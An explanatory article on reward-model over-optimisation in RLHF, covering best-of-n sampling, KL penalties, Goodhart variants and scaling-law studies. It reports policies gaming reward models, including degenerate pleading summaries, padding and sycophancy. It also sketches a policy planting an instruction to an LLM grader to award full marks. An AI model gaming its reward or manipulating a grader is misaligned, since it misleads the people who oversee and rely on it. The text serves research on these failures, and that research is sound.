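# Reward model over-optimisation and the case for sampling below the highest reward

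## What is a learned reward model, and how is text optimised against it?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a candidate answer and returns a single number predicting how much people would like the answer. Developers of language models use it in place of human judges, mainly because human judgement is slow and expensive. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had about 65,000 human comparisons, but each of their main training runs needed scores for a million machine-written summaries, which the reward model supplied.

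A team at OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train a language model to summarise posts from the website Reddit, and their version of the procedure became a template for later work. They first took a language model already trained on a large body of text and trained it further to imitate summaries written by people. They then showed paid labellers pairs of summaries of the same post, asked which was better, and trained a reward model on the answers. Finally, they adjusted the language model so that its summaries would earn higher scores from the reward model. Labellers preferred the resulting model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. That model had 1.3 billion parameters, and the figure for a model ten times its size trained only by imitation was 43%.

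In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a rule for choosing what to do. Here it means the language model as a generator of text. The reference policy is the language model before it is optimised against the reward model. In the Reddit project, that was the imitation-trained summariser.

### From comparisons to a score

Labellers do not hand out scores. They choose between two texts, and the score has to come from the choices. The bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests, which ties the probability that a person prefers text A to text B to the gap between their scores r(A) and r(B):

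P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give even odds, and a gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 1.6. To train the network, developers use the formula to compute the probability of the labeller's actual choice in each comparison. The loss for that comparison is minus the logarithm of this probability, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss.

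Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the Reddit pipeline with openly available models and printed several summaries of one post. Their reward model gave one machine-written summary 2.87 and another 1.35. The gap is 1.52, so the predicted chance that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring summary is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.52)), or 82%. If this pair were in the training data and the labeller agreed, the loss would be 0.20. If the labeller chose the other summary, the loss would be 1.72, and training would push the two scores closer together. The human-written summary of the post scored −1.66, so the predicted chance that a labeller would prefer the summary that scored 2.87 is 99%.

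The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and a score of 2.87 has no meaning by itself. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0.

Labellers' choices are noisy. In the Reddit project, they agreed on 72% of the training comparisons. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, put typical agreement between annotators at 60–75%, and their reward models predicted unseen comparisons with about the same accuracy. The score is therefore a proxy reward, an approximation that a computer can optimise. On any given text, it may differ from the true reward, which is the quality that people want.

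### Two ways of using the score

Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model as it is and applies the score when someone asks for an answer:

1. Draw n answers to the prompt from the reference policy.
2. Score each of them with the reward model.
3. Return the answer with the highest score and discard the rest.

A larger n buys a higher score and costs more computation for every answer. It also moves the output further from what the reference policy would normally write, and researchers need a measure of that movement if they are to compare one method with another. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π(y) is the probability that the optimised model writes text y, and π₀(y) the probability that the reference policy does, then

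KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)), over texts y drawn from π

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose the reference policy answers a question with A half the time and B half the time, and the optimised model answers A nine times in ten. The log ratio is log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 for A and log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 for B. Weighting each ratio by how often the optimised model gives that answer, then adding the results, gives a divergence of 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61 = 0.37 nats. A model that always answered A would have a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is modest because A was already a common answer. If the reference policy had answered A only once in a million tries, the same model would have a divergence of 13.8 nats.

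For best-of-n, researchers commonly quote a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. This gives 3.2 nats for n = 64 and 8.4 nats for the 12,500 samples that Coste and colleagues drew per prompt. Each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound. In the example with two equally likely answers, if A has the higher score, best-of-4 returns A 15 times in 16. The true divergence is 0.46 nats, but the formula gives 0.64. The formula is nearly exact when the n draws almost never include the same text twice, as is normal with long answers.

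Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, in the Reddit project proximal policy optimisation (PPO), nudges the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The computation falls mostly on the training run (about 320 GPU-days for the larger model of Stiennon and colleagues), after which each answer needs only one draw. The quantity that training tries to maximise is

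expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β is a number that the developer picks. This is the KL-regularised objective. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's texts close to those on which the reward model had trained. They set β to 0.05, and their two final policies ended up 18 and 14 nats from their starting points, so the penalty took 0.9 and 0.7 points off the average score.

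The objective has an exact solution, the tilted distribution, in which π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Each text's probability under the reference policy is weighted by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If A scores 1 and B scores 0 in the example above, the policy answers A 73% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.25. As β approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring text approaches 1. Reinforcement learning approximates this solution but may not reach it.

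KL figures for best-of-n and PPO are hard to compare directly. When Stiennon and colleagues matched policies from the two methods for average score, labellers found the summaries about equally good, but the PPO policies had a higher KL divergence from the reference policy.

### Overfitting and over-optimisation

Two failures with similar names can undermine this arrangement. Overfitting happens while the reward model is being trained, when the network comes to fit its training comparisons better than new ones. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the 2022 paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, a single pass through the data was enough to overfit the reward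 model. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt at once. The reward models still predicted the choices of people whose choices were in the training data slightly better (72.4% accuracy) than those of other people (69.6%).

Over-optimisation happens later, during policy training or best-of-n selection. The optimiser moves towards texts that the reward model scores too highly, and past some point the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a network does well on one set of data and badly on another by the same measure. An over-optimised policy does improve on its measure, but that measure only approximates the true reward, so this is an example of Goodhart's law.

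*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) uses an example with three possible answers to show how overfitting can lead directly to over-optimisation. Answer 1 has a true reward of 1, and answers 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0. Labellers compare answers 1 and 2 a thousand times, so the reward model gets that gap about right. They compare answers 1 and 3 only once, and under the Bradley–Terry formula the labeller prefers answer 3 with probability 0.27. If that happens, the training loss on this comparison keeps shrinking as the score of answer 3 rises further above that of answer 1, and no finite gap minimises it. Trained to the end, the reward model puts answer 3 infinitely far ahead, and a policy that maximises the score picks it every time. A KL penalty of fixed strength does not prevent this in this extreme case, because the tilted distribution puts all its weight on an answer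 with an infinitely higher score if the reference policy gives that answer any probability.

Training for real reward models stops long before their scores can grow without limit, but they share the underlying weakness. Their training data contain many examples of some kinds of text and very few of others, and where examples are scarce, a few accidental choices can determine the score.

Even without overfitting, a reward model can misjudge text unlike its training data, and this is the larger problem. Developers test a reward model on comparisons they held back from training, but the texts in those comparisons usually come from much the same sources as the training data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) notes that reinforcement learning keeps querying the reward model on new samples from the policy, which may lie outside the reward model's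 training data. A reward model can therefore do well on held-out comparisons of ordinary summaries and still be badly wrong about the strange ones that a policy writes after long training.

### The over-optimised summaries of 2020

Stiennon and colleagues tested for this failure by training a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, each with a weaker KL penalty than the last. Labellers then compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, and under the heaviest optimisation the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

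The paper includes samples from a policy 250 nats from its starting point. One summarises a Reddit post complaining that a landlord had left a fridge broken for a month. It begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", continues with "negatively effecting lease both financially and relationally", includes swearing about the landlord's behaviour and ends with "please pls halp". Summaries of posts about taking up gymnastics, a password left saved on a work computer and a flatmate's rent followed nearly the same pattern, down to the misspellings. The researchers observed that the summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post.

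Part of this pattern, the plea for help, has a plausible origin. About two thirds of the posts in the data concerned relationships, and many posters wanted advice, so a good summary often included a request for help. The team tested their final reward models on a forum where people tell embarrassing stories without asking for anything. In about two thirds of cases, the smaller model scored the human-written summary higher with "What should I do?" added to the end than without it. An error of that size does little harm while the policy writes ordinary summaries. Under heavy optimisation, the policy can easily raise its score by ending every summary with a plea for help.

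These old samples come from a small model that its makers deliberately pushed to more than ten times the KL divergence of their final policies. The failure also happens by accident. Two of the smallest models that Huang and colleagues trained, at the ordinary penalty of 0.05, drifted to about 50 and 85 nats and began to write whole sentences without spaces between the words. Both runs had higher totals on the training objective than their sibling runs, but GPT-3.5, as the judge, preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells another accident, in which an OpenAI team under Paul Christiano, who also led the summarisation project, over-optimised a GPT model for positive sentiment, and the model steered every text towards a wedding party.

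Developers now collect fresh comparisons on the policy's new outputs and retrain the reward model between rounds. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found that over-optimisation tends to shrink from one round to the next. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) still lists over-optimisation as a major open problem and adds that repeated retraining brings diminishing gains.

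Retraining the reward model is meant to make its scores more trustworthy. Another remedy is to keep the faulty model but deliberately accept less than its highest scores, which may be where it is most likely to be wrong. For example, a developer could draw 64 answers and return one picked at random from the eight that score highest, or train a policy only until it reaches a good score. Lower-reward sampling, as the term is used here, means any rule that deliberately chooses text scoring below the highest proxy reward the method could have reached. It gives up some of the reward model's guidance along with some of its errors, so it is worth doing only where avoiding those errors matters more than keeping the guidance.

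## Why does a higher score stop meaning a better text?

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. With reward models, the regularity is that higher-scoring texts are mostly better. It holds among the texts that labellers compared, but it can break down among the texts that an optimiser finds. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this happens, which for text amount to selection for noise (regressional), failure outside the training distribution (extremal), correlation without causation (causal) and manipulation of the scorer (adversarial). Several often occur together, but the distinction matters here because choosing a lower-scoring text helps against some of them and only reduces quality with others.

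### Selection for noise

A text can earn a high score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and picking the highest score selects for both. For example, a reward model may score a summary half a point too high because it contains a phrase that appeared by chance in several winning summaries in the training data. Among many summaries of similar quality, that one has a good chance of scoring highest. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this regressional effect the most fundamental of their four variants of Goodhart's law, since no inexact measure can avoid it.

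Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for its size. Let X be the true quality of a text and Z the reward model's error, so that the proxy reward is X + Z. Suppose that X and Z are independent and that both follow normal distributions. The expected value of X then rises in a straight line with the proxy reward. The slope of that line is the covariance of X with X + Z, divided by the variance of X + Z. Because X and Z are independent, the covariance is simply Var(X), and the variance is Var(X) + Var(Z). For a text with proxy reward s, this gives

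expected true quality = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where E[X] and E[Z] are the average quality and the average error over all texts. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so a proxy gain of 4 points yields a true gain of 2. The symmetry of the case leads to the same answer without the formula: quality and error vary equally, so on average each supplies half of any unusually high score. If the error has three times the variance of the quality, a proxy gain of 4 yields a true gain of only 1.

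The fraction stays above zero however noisy the scores are, as long as texts differ in quality. A higher score therefore always means a better text on average, and sampling below the highest score would only lower the expected quality. Suppose a developer draws 64 answers and can return either the top one or one picked at random from the best eight. With equal variances, the top answer is on average about 1.7 standard deviations better than a typical answer, and the random pick about 1.1.

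The result does not depend on the exact shape of the normal curve. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proved that best-of-n never gets worse with more draws for a broad class of independent errors whose extreme values are at least exponentially rare. With normal errors, quality keeps rising towards the best possible, while with Laplace errors, which have somewhat fatter tails, it levels off. Heavy-tailed errors are the exception. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) likewise found that the tail of the error determines whether over-optimisation is merely useless or harmful.

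In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. They concluded that either the noise violated the formula's assumptions or some other variant of Goodhart's law applied.

### Failure outside the training distribution

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches texts for which score and quality are related differently than in the training data. For example, people tend to prefer longer answers, and reward models can pick up this bias, as the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes. The preference may even be right within the range of lengths that labellers saw, since a 200-word answer can often explain more than a 100-word one.

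Suppose the true quality of an answer with L words is L/50 − (L/200)², which rises up to 400 words and then falls as the answer becomes tedious. All the training answers have between 100 and 200 words, and the reward model learns a straight line that matches the true quality at those two lengths.

| Length in words | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 150 | 2.44 | 2.38 |
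| 200 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 400 | 4.00 | 5.50 |
| 800 | 0.00 | 10.50 |

This reward model's error on the training answers is never more than 0.07 points. Optimising against it improves answers up to 400 words long, although the score already exaggerates the gain. Beyond that length, each extra word raises the score and lowers the quality. Stopping at a score of 5.5 would return the best possible answer, while continuing to 10.5 would return a worthless one.

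Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two sources of such failures. In the example, the reward model has learned too simple a relation, missing curvature that was too slight to notice in the training data. In other cases, the true relation changes at some point. For instance, a language model may add useful facts up to a certain length, then run out and begin to repeat itself. Even if a reward model fitted the shorter answers perfectly, those answers would contain no evidence of the change.

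Gao and colleagues expected extremal Goodhart to be the main reason the true reward fell in their experiments. They also report that, in other experiments with the same set-up, optimised policies wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones. Lambert mentions another failure, in which a policy repeats rare tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) because quirks of the reward model's training have given those tokens high scores.

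Gui and colleagues may have found another case when they changed the format of a reward model's input. A language model wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems, and a reward model called Tulu-3 8B scored them. When the reward model received the question and answer in its usual chat format, the share of correct selections showed no clear decline as the number of draws grew. When it received only the answer, laid out as if a user had written it, that share peaked at about four draws and was six percentage points lower at 256. Hiding the question while keeping the usual format produced no clear decline. The missing question alone therefore does not explain the failure, and the unfamiliar layout may have contributed.

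The case for sampling below the highest reward is strongest here. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of intelligent agents, typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart, and optimising too hard leads away from them. In the length example, a policy that rarely writes more than 400 words is safe until the optimiser pushes it to write longer texts.

### Correlation without causation

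Length can also be a misleading sign of quality inside the training distribution. Suppose that well-informed answers tend to be long because they contain more information, and that labellers prefer them for that information. Length then predicts quality in the training data, and the reward model may learn to reward length itself. A policy can then raise its score by padding its answers without adding information. Manheim and Garrabrant call this causal Goodhart, where someone intervenes on a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. They compare it to a teacher changing pupils' grades, which raises the measure without teaching the pupils anything. The pleas for help in the over-optimised Reddit summaries probably arose in much the same way.

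By their definition, causal Goodhart requires an intervention, and selecting among existing cases is not enough. This suggests that best-of-n and reinforcement learning differ. Best-of-n chooses among answers the reference policy would write anyway, and the longer ones may well still be better informed. Reinforcement learning changes how the policy writes, so it can produce length without information and destroy the correlation between the two. Gao and colleagues do not draw this distinction. They expected causal Goodhart to look much like noise in their data, with part of each gain in score bringing no gain in quality.

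As long as readers don't mind the padding, a lower-scoring answer is no better than a higher-scoring one. Once they do mind it, true quality falls as the score rises, so stopping earlier helps for the same reason as in the 800-word example. A reward model that measured information directly would help in both cases.

### Manipulation of the scorer

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party that has its own goals and knowingly exploits the measure. Suppose the scorer is a language model that grades each answer. A policy could add a sentence to its answer instructing the grader to award full marks. That sentence may earn full marks for a poor answer, and the policy could use it whenever a high score served its goals.

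Gao and colleagues thought their GPT-3 series models were too weak for adversarial strategies, so they did not expect their experiments to capture this effect. They warned that the regular patterns they measured might not hold for more capable systems.

Training can also produce texts that sway the judge without any intention to do so. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made it extremely sycophantic. In an exchange that Lambert reprints, a user reports feeling like both a god and a prophet, and the model calls this "incredibly powerful". Lambert explains that preference data can reinforce such behaviour by giving too much weight to support and too little to accuracy. Gao and colleagues mention an older case, in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. In both cases the error begins with people's judgements, before any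 reward model has learned from them, so an experiment that treats those judgements as the true reward will not detect it.

Picking answers below the top score gives weak protection against deliberate manipulation. A policy that can control its score, and has learned that the developer picks from the best tenth of answers, can produce answers that score in that range. If flattery raises scores only a little, it will also be common in answers that score well below the top.

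### The winner's curse

When several bidders in an auction estimate the value of the same item, the highest bid usually comes from someone who overestimated it. The winner therefore tends to overpay, even if the estimates are right on average. Economists call this the winner's curse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to best-of-n. With more candidates, the winning text is more likely to be one whose score far exceeds its quality.

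If all the candidates are equally good and the scoring errors are normal with mean zero, the score of a single candidate is right on average. The highest of 64 scores is too high by an average of about 2.3 standard deviations of the error, and the highest of 1,000 by about 3.2. The individual scores are just as accurate in a larger sample, so the bias comes entirely from selecting the highest.

This alone is no reason to choose a different text. A sensible bidder responds to the winner's curse by bidding less. Likewise, a developer facing independent noise of equal size on every text should expect less of the winner than its score suggests, but should still return it. *Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as apparently the easiest kind to beat, because one can use Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating an estimate on new evidence) to calculate how far to discount a noisy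 measurement. Discounting all texts equally leaves their order unchanged. If the error is larger for some texts than for others, the order can change, and the text with the highest score may no longer be the best choice.

### Why a low average error does not prevent it

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average performance, such as how often it picks the better of two texts. But optimisation depends on how accurate the model is among the highest scores. When a developer returns the highest-scoring of 64 draws, nearly half of the returned texts come from the top 1% of the reference policy's scores. Errors confined to that 1% could spoil nearly half of what users see, but they would barely change an average over all texts.

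Gui and colleagues derived a limit on how visible such errors are. If two reward models lead to the same quality at every score level except in the top fraction δ, their best-of-n results can differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ of the full range of quality. For errors in the top thousandth, the limit is 0.8% of the range at 8 draws, 6% at 64 and 63% at 1,000. A developer who tests a reward model with 8 draws per prompt could find nothing wrong with it and still see quality fall at 1,000. Gui and colleagues also showed that no test with a finite number of draws can rule out a decline with more draws.

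They then simulated reward models whose errors were normally distributed but larger for worse texts. One of these ranked 83% of pairs correctly, yet the quality of the selected texts peaked at 32 draws and then fell substantially. Bad texts usually got low scores, but their scores varied so much that, with enough draws, a bad text got the highest score.

Even a scorer that causes no decline can limit how much best-of-n improves the answers. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) gives a formula for best-of-n when the scorer can only mark answers as right or wrong. Suppose one answer in ten is right, and the scorer passes 5% of the wrong answers and fails 10% of the right ones. It judges 94.5% of answers correctly. But of every 1,000 answers, it passes 90 right ones and 45 wrong ones, so best-of-n returns a right answer at most two thirds of the time, no matter how many answers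 the developer draws. When right answers are rare, passing wrong answers lowers this limit much more than failing right ones. Doubling the share of wrong answers passed, to 10%, would lower the limit to 50%, while doubling the share of right answers failed, to 20%, would lower it only to 64%.

Accuracy also doesn't determine how quickly a reward model improves a policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, for almost any two levels of accuracy, there are reward models with those levels such that the first improves the true reward much more slowly than the second. This can happen even when the first is more accurate. The slower one gives the policy's initial texts scores that are too similar, so training gets little signal. The proof doesn't address whether quality later falls.

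### Where the errors must lie

Gui and colleagues also state exactly when best-of-n can get worse. Rank the reference policy's texts by proxy reward, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of the texts at position u, where 0 is the lowest score and 1 the highest. The average quality of the text that best-of-n returns is

∫ Q(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ du, for u from 0 to 1

As n grows, the weight n × uⁿ⁻¹ shifts towards u = 1. If Q rises all the way to u = 1, more draws always help, so they can do harm only if Q falls somewhere.

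Lower-reward sampling can likewise return better text than picking the highest score only if the texts at the very top are worse, on average, than some group of texts below them. This requires the reward model's errors to be concentrated among the highest-scoring texts and large enough to reverse the order of quality there. If the scores near the top are only uninformative, Q is flat there, and a lower-scoring text is on average no better or worse than the top one.

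A reward model's errors matter most among the texts it scores highest. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses the tilted distribution, which is the exact optimum of KL-regularised training, for a case in which proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With the penalty strength β at 0.1, the lower-scoring half of texts receives only 0.7% of the probability, so errors in that half have little effect. If the reward model ranks the best half of texts in reverse and the rest correctly, increasingly strong optimisation leads to a text of median quality, but if it reverses only the worst half, optimisation still leads to the best text.

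They also measured accuracy, but for a different kind of scorer, a checklist of criteria that one language model writes for each prompt and another applies. The checklists agreed with the judge, GPT-4.1, on 66.2% of pairs of answers from a weaker model and 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. The second figure is below chance partly because they counted ties as mistakes, and two good answers often satisfied the same criteria. Good answers are also harder to tell apart. The result shows that these scores carry less information near the top, but not that quality declines there.

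Evidence for an actual reversal comes from tasks with checkable answers. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, used six reward models to score answers to mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 answers for each pairing of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. One plausible reason is that wrong answers range from obvious nonsense to polished arguments with a single hidden slip. If both sets of scores are normal, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one after roughly

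n = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

draws. With averages 1 point apart and standard deviations 0.5 apart, this is about 7 draws. With standard deviations 0.25 apart, it is about 3,000.

Gui and colleagues found such reversals to be rare at smaller numbers of draws. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, 65 combinations in all, with 32 answers to each prompt. In six combinations, all of which involved writing short programs, the four highest-scoring answers were correct less often than the average answer. In one of these, with the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, the share of correct selections peaked at two draws and was about six percentage points lower at 32. In three others, the share began to fall with the second draw, so ignoring the scores would have given better results. The reward models with unreliable top scores also tended to rank answers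 poorly in general, and ordinary ranking accuracy predicted the problem about as well as a test of the top scores did.

The two studies are compatible, because a small difference in spread may have a visible effect only after thousands of draws. But both cover tasks whose results a computer can check. Neither measures the point at which quality starts to fall in essays, advice and conversation, where padding and flattery are most likely to raise the score.

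## How much optimisation does it take before quality falls?

The hacking threshold is the strength of optimisation beyond which true quality falls. Measuring it with human judges is expensive because it requires estimates of quality at many different strengths, and telling neighbouring estimates apart takes many judgements. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense in 2022 by using a large reward model instead of human judges, and later researchers have mostly copied their design.

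"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (Gao et al., 2022) treats the score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true, or "gold", reward. The researchers used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer with the higher gold score. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models on the rest, in sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using best-of-n and PPO, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. They shifted the scores so that the unoptimised language model averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

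The proxy reward kept climbing as they optimised harder. The gold reward climbed at first and later fell.

### Two fitted curves

To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues used d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. For small changes to a policy, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like a distance. The gain in gold reward, R, followed a different formula for each method:

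best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Quality rises faster at first when α is larger, and peaks earlier and lower when β is larger. Both constants come from fitting the formula to the data, and they vary with the method and the reward model.

The researchers tried several formulas and kept the two that fitted best, without deriving either from a theory. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinitely steep slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small changes. They chose the formula for best-of-n after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000.

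The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n follows from the weight n × uⁿ⁻¹ that the method gives to a text at position u in the ranking by score. The divergence is the average logarithm of that weight among winning texts, which is log n + (n − 1) × (the average of log u). Among winners, log u averages −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. In a post on the mathematics of best-of-n, OpenAI approximates the method as taking a text from the top 1/n of the distribution, which would give a divergence of exactly log n nats.

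The formula gives 1.8 nats for 16 draws, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. Most of the improvement in ranking comes early. Beirami and colleagues proved that the best of n draws beats a single draw, by the reward model's own scores, at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is already 94% for 16 draws.

### Where the curves peak

The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is where log d = α/β − 1, with a gain of βd.

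If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats. Reaching that peak takes about 1,400 draws and raises the gold reward by 1.25 standard deviations. The gain is already 0.94 with only 12 draws, and it falls to 1.16 with 60,000. If a better reward model halved β, the peak would move to 25 nats, and best-of-n would need about 200 billion draws to reach it. A moderate improvement in the reward model can therefore put the peak beyond the number of draws a developer could practically make.

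The formulas also show how much it costs to miss the peak. The shares below hold for any positive α and β.

| KL divergence, compared with the peak | Share of the peak gain, best-of-n | Share of the peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Half | 91% | 95% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

Stopping too early by some factor always leaves quality higher than stopping too late by the same factor. A developer who doesn't know where the peak is should therefore stop before their best guess of its location, as long as the curves have this shape.

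The curves are averages over many questions, and single questions can behave differently. Gao and colleagues print the answers that best-of-n chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked one about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The potholes answer is wrong but has a higher gold score than the correct answer, "A sponge", so a rising gold score does not guarantee that the answers are improving.

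### What moves the peak

Larger proxies allowed more optimisation before quality fell. For best-of-n, both α and β changed smoothly with the proxy's size, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size, and only β fell as the proxies grew. The peak depends exponentially on α/β, so small changes in either coefficient can move it a long way. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7 nats to 20. According to the same formula, retraining the reward model during optimisation should also delay the fall.

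More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's preferences barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not raise the gold score, while training on 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially. Larger proxies did not need much less data to pass this minimum, although the researchers warned that other findings inside OpenAI contradicted this.

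"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that size mattered less than the researchers had expected. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

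"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also varied the KL penalty, which was set to zero in all its other reinforcement learning runs. A penalty made training settle at a smaller KL divergence, but at any given divergence the gold score was the same with or without it, so the penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping training early. The penalised policies earned higher proxy scores at the same divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. The paper warns that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. In an online discussion, its first author, posting as leogao, said that other settings had not always produced it and that the team was less confident in it than in their other results, though they had seen the same behaviour in other environments.

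### Why there is no safe number of nats

As in the Reddit project, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a given reward, and more to pass the peak. Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, puts the difference in Gao and colleagues' results at about tenfold. Some of PPO's changes to a policy are unrelated to the reward but still add to the divergence. When Gao's team compared the two methods at equal proxy reward, the curves looked much more alike, although the gold reward rose higher under reinforcement learning before it fell.

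A developer can therefore infer little about one method's limit from the other's. The limit may also differ between projects. In its post on best-of-n, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning in settings such as summarisation could typically reach about 10 nats before true quality fell. But the final summarisation policies of Stiennon and colleagues were at 14 and 18 nats, and labellers preferred their summaries to human-written ones.

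The gold model limits what we can conclude from any of these figures. It belongs to the same family as the proxies, so the two may share errors that the experiment cannot reveal. It also leaves out errors in people's judgements, which leogao thought could account for most of the difficulty of specifying the right goal. Lambert describes a method that needs no gold model. Anthropic researchers split their human comparisons in half, trained one preference model on each half, optimised a policy against the first model and scored it with both. If the two scores diverge, the policy is exploiting quirks of the first model. But if the labellers favoured flattery, that bias would be in both halves and the method would miss it.

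### More data and a larger gold model

The closest recent replication, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), uses much larger models. It examines how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of data, which Gao and colleagues could not express in a clean formula. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 draws, or 8 nats.

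Their theory sets two ceilings on the gain, assuming that the true quality of texts follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The first comes from the optimisation budget. A budget of K nats is roughly enough to pick the best of e^K texts, which lies about σ√(2K) above the average. The second comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different texts and, in this simplified model, give no information about any others. If a fraction p of all texts are relevant to a given prompt, the gain cannot exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

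Increasing the KL budget past the point where the two ceilings meet cannot produce further gains. That point rises with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons raise it by up to 2.3 nats, which is equivalent to about ten times as many draws.

In the experiments, the peak gain grew in proportion to √(log M), as predicted. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation between reward models, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. Log M explained 99.0%, too close to tell the two formulas apart using that proxy's data. Under either formula, returns diminish quickly. For example, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. The pattern held when Aouad and colleagues added noise that reversed a third of the labels, and when they replaced best-of-n with an approximation of the tilted distribution. However, they did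 not train any policies, and a ceiling explains why gains must stop but not why quality then falls.

### Training without a separate reward model

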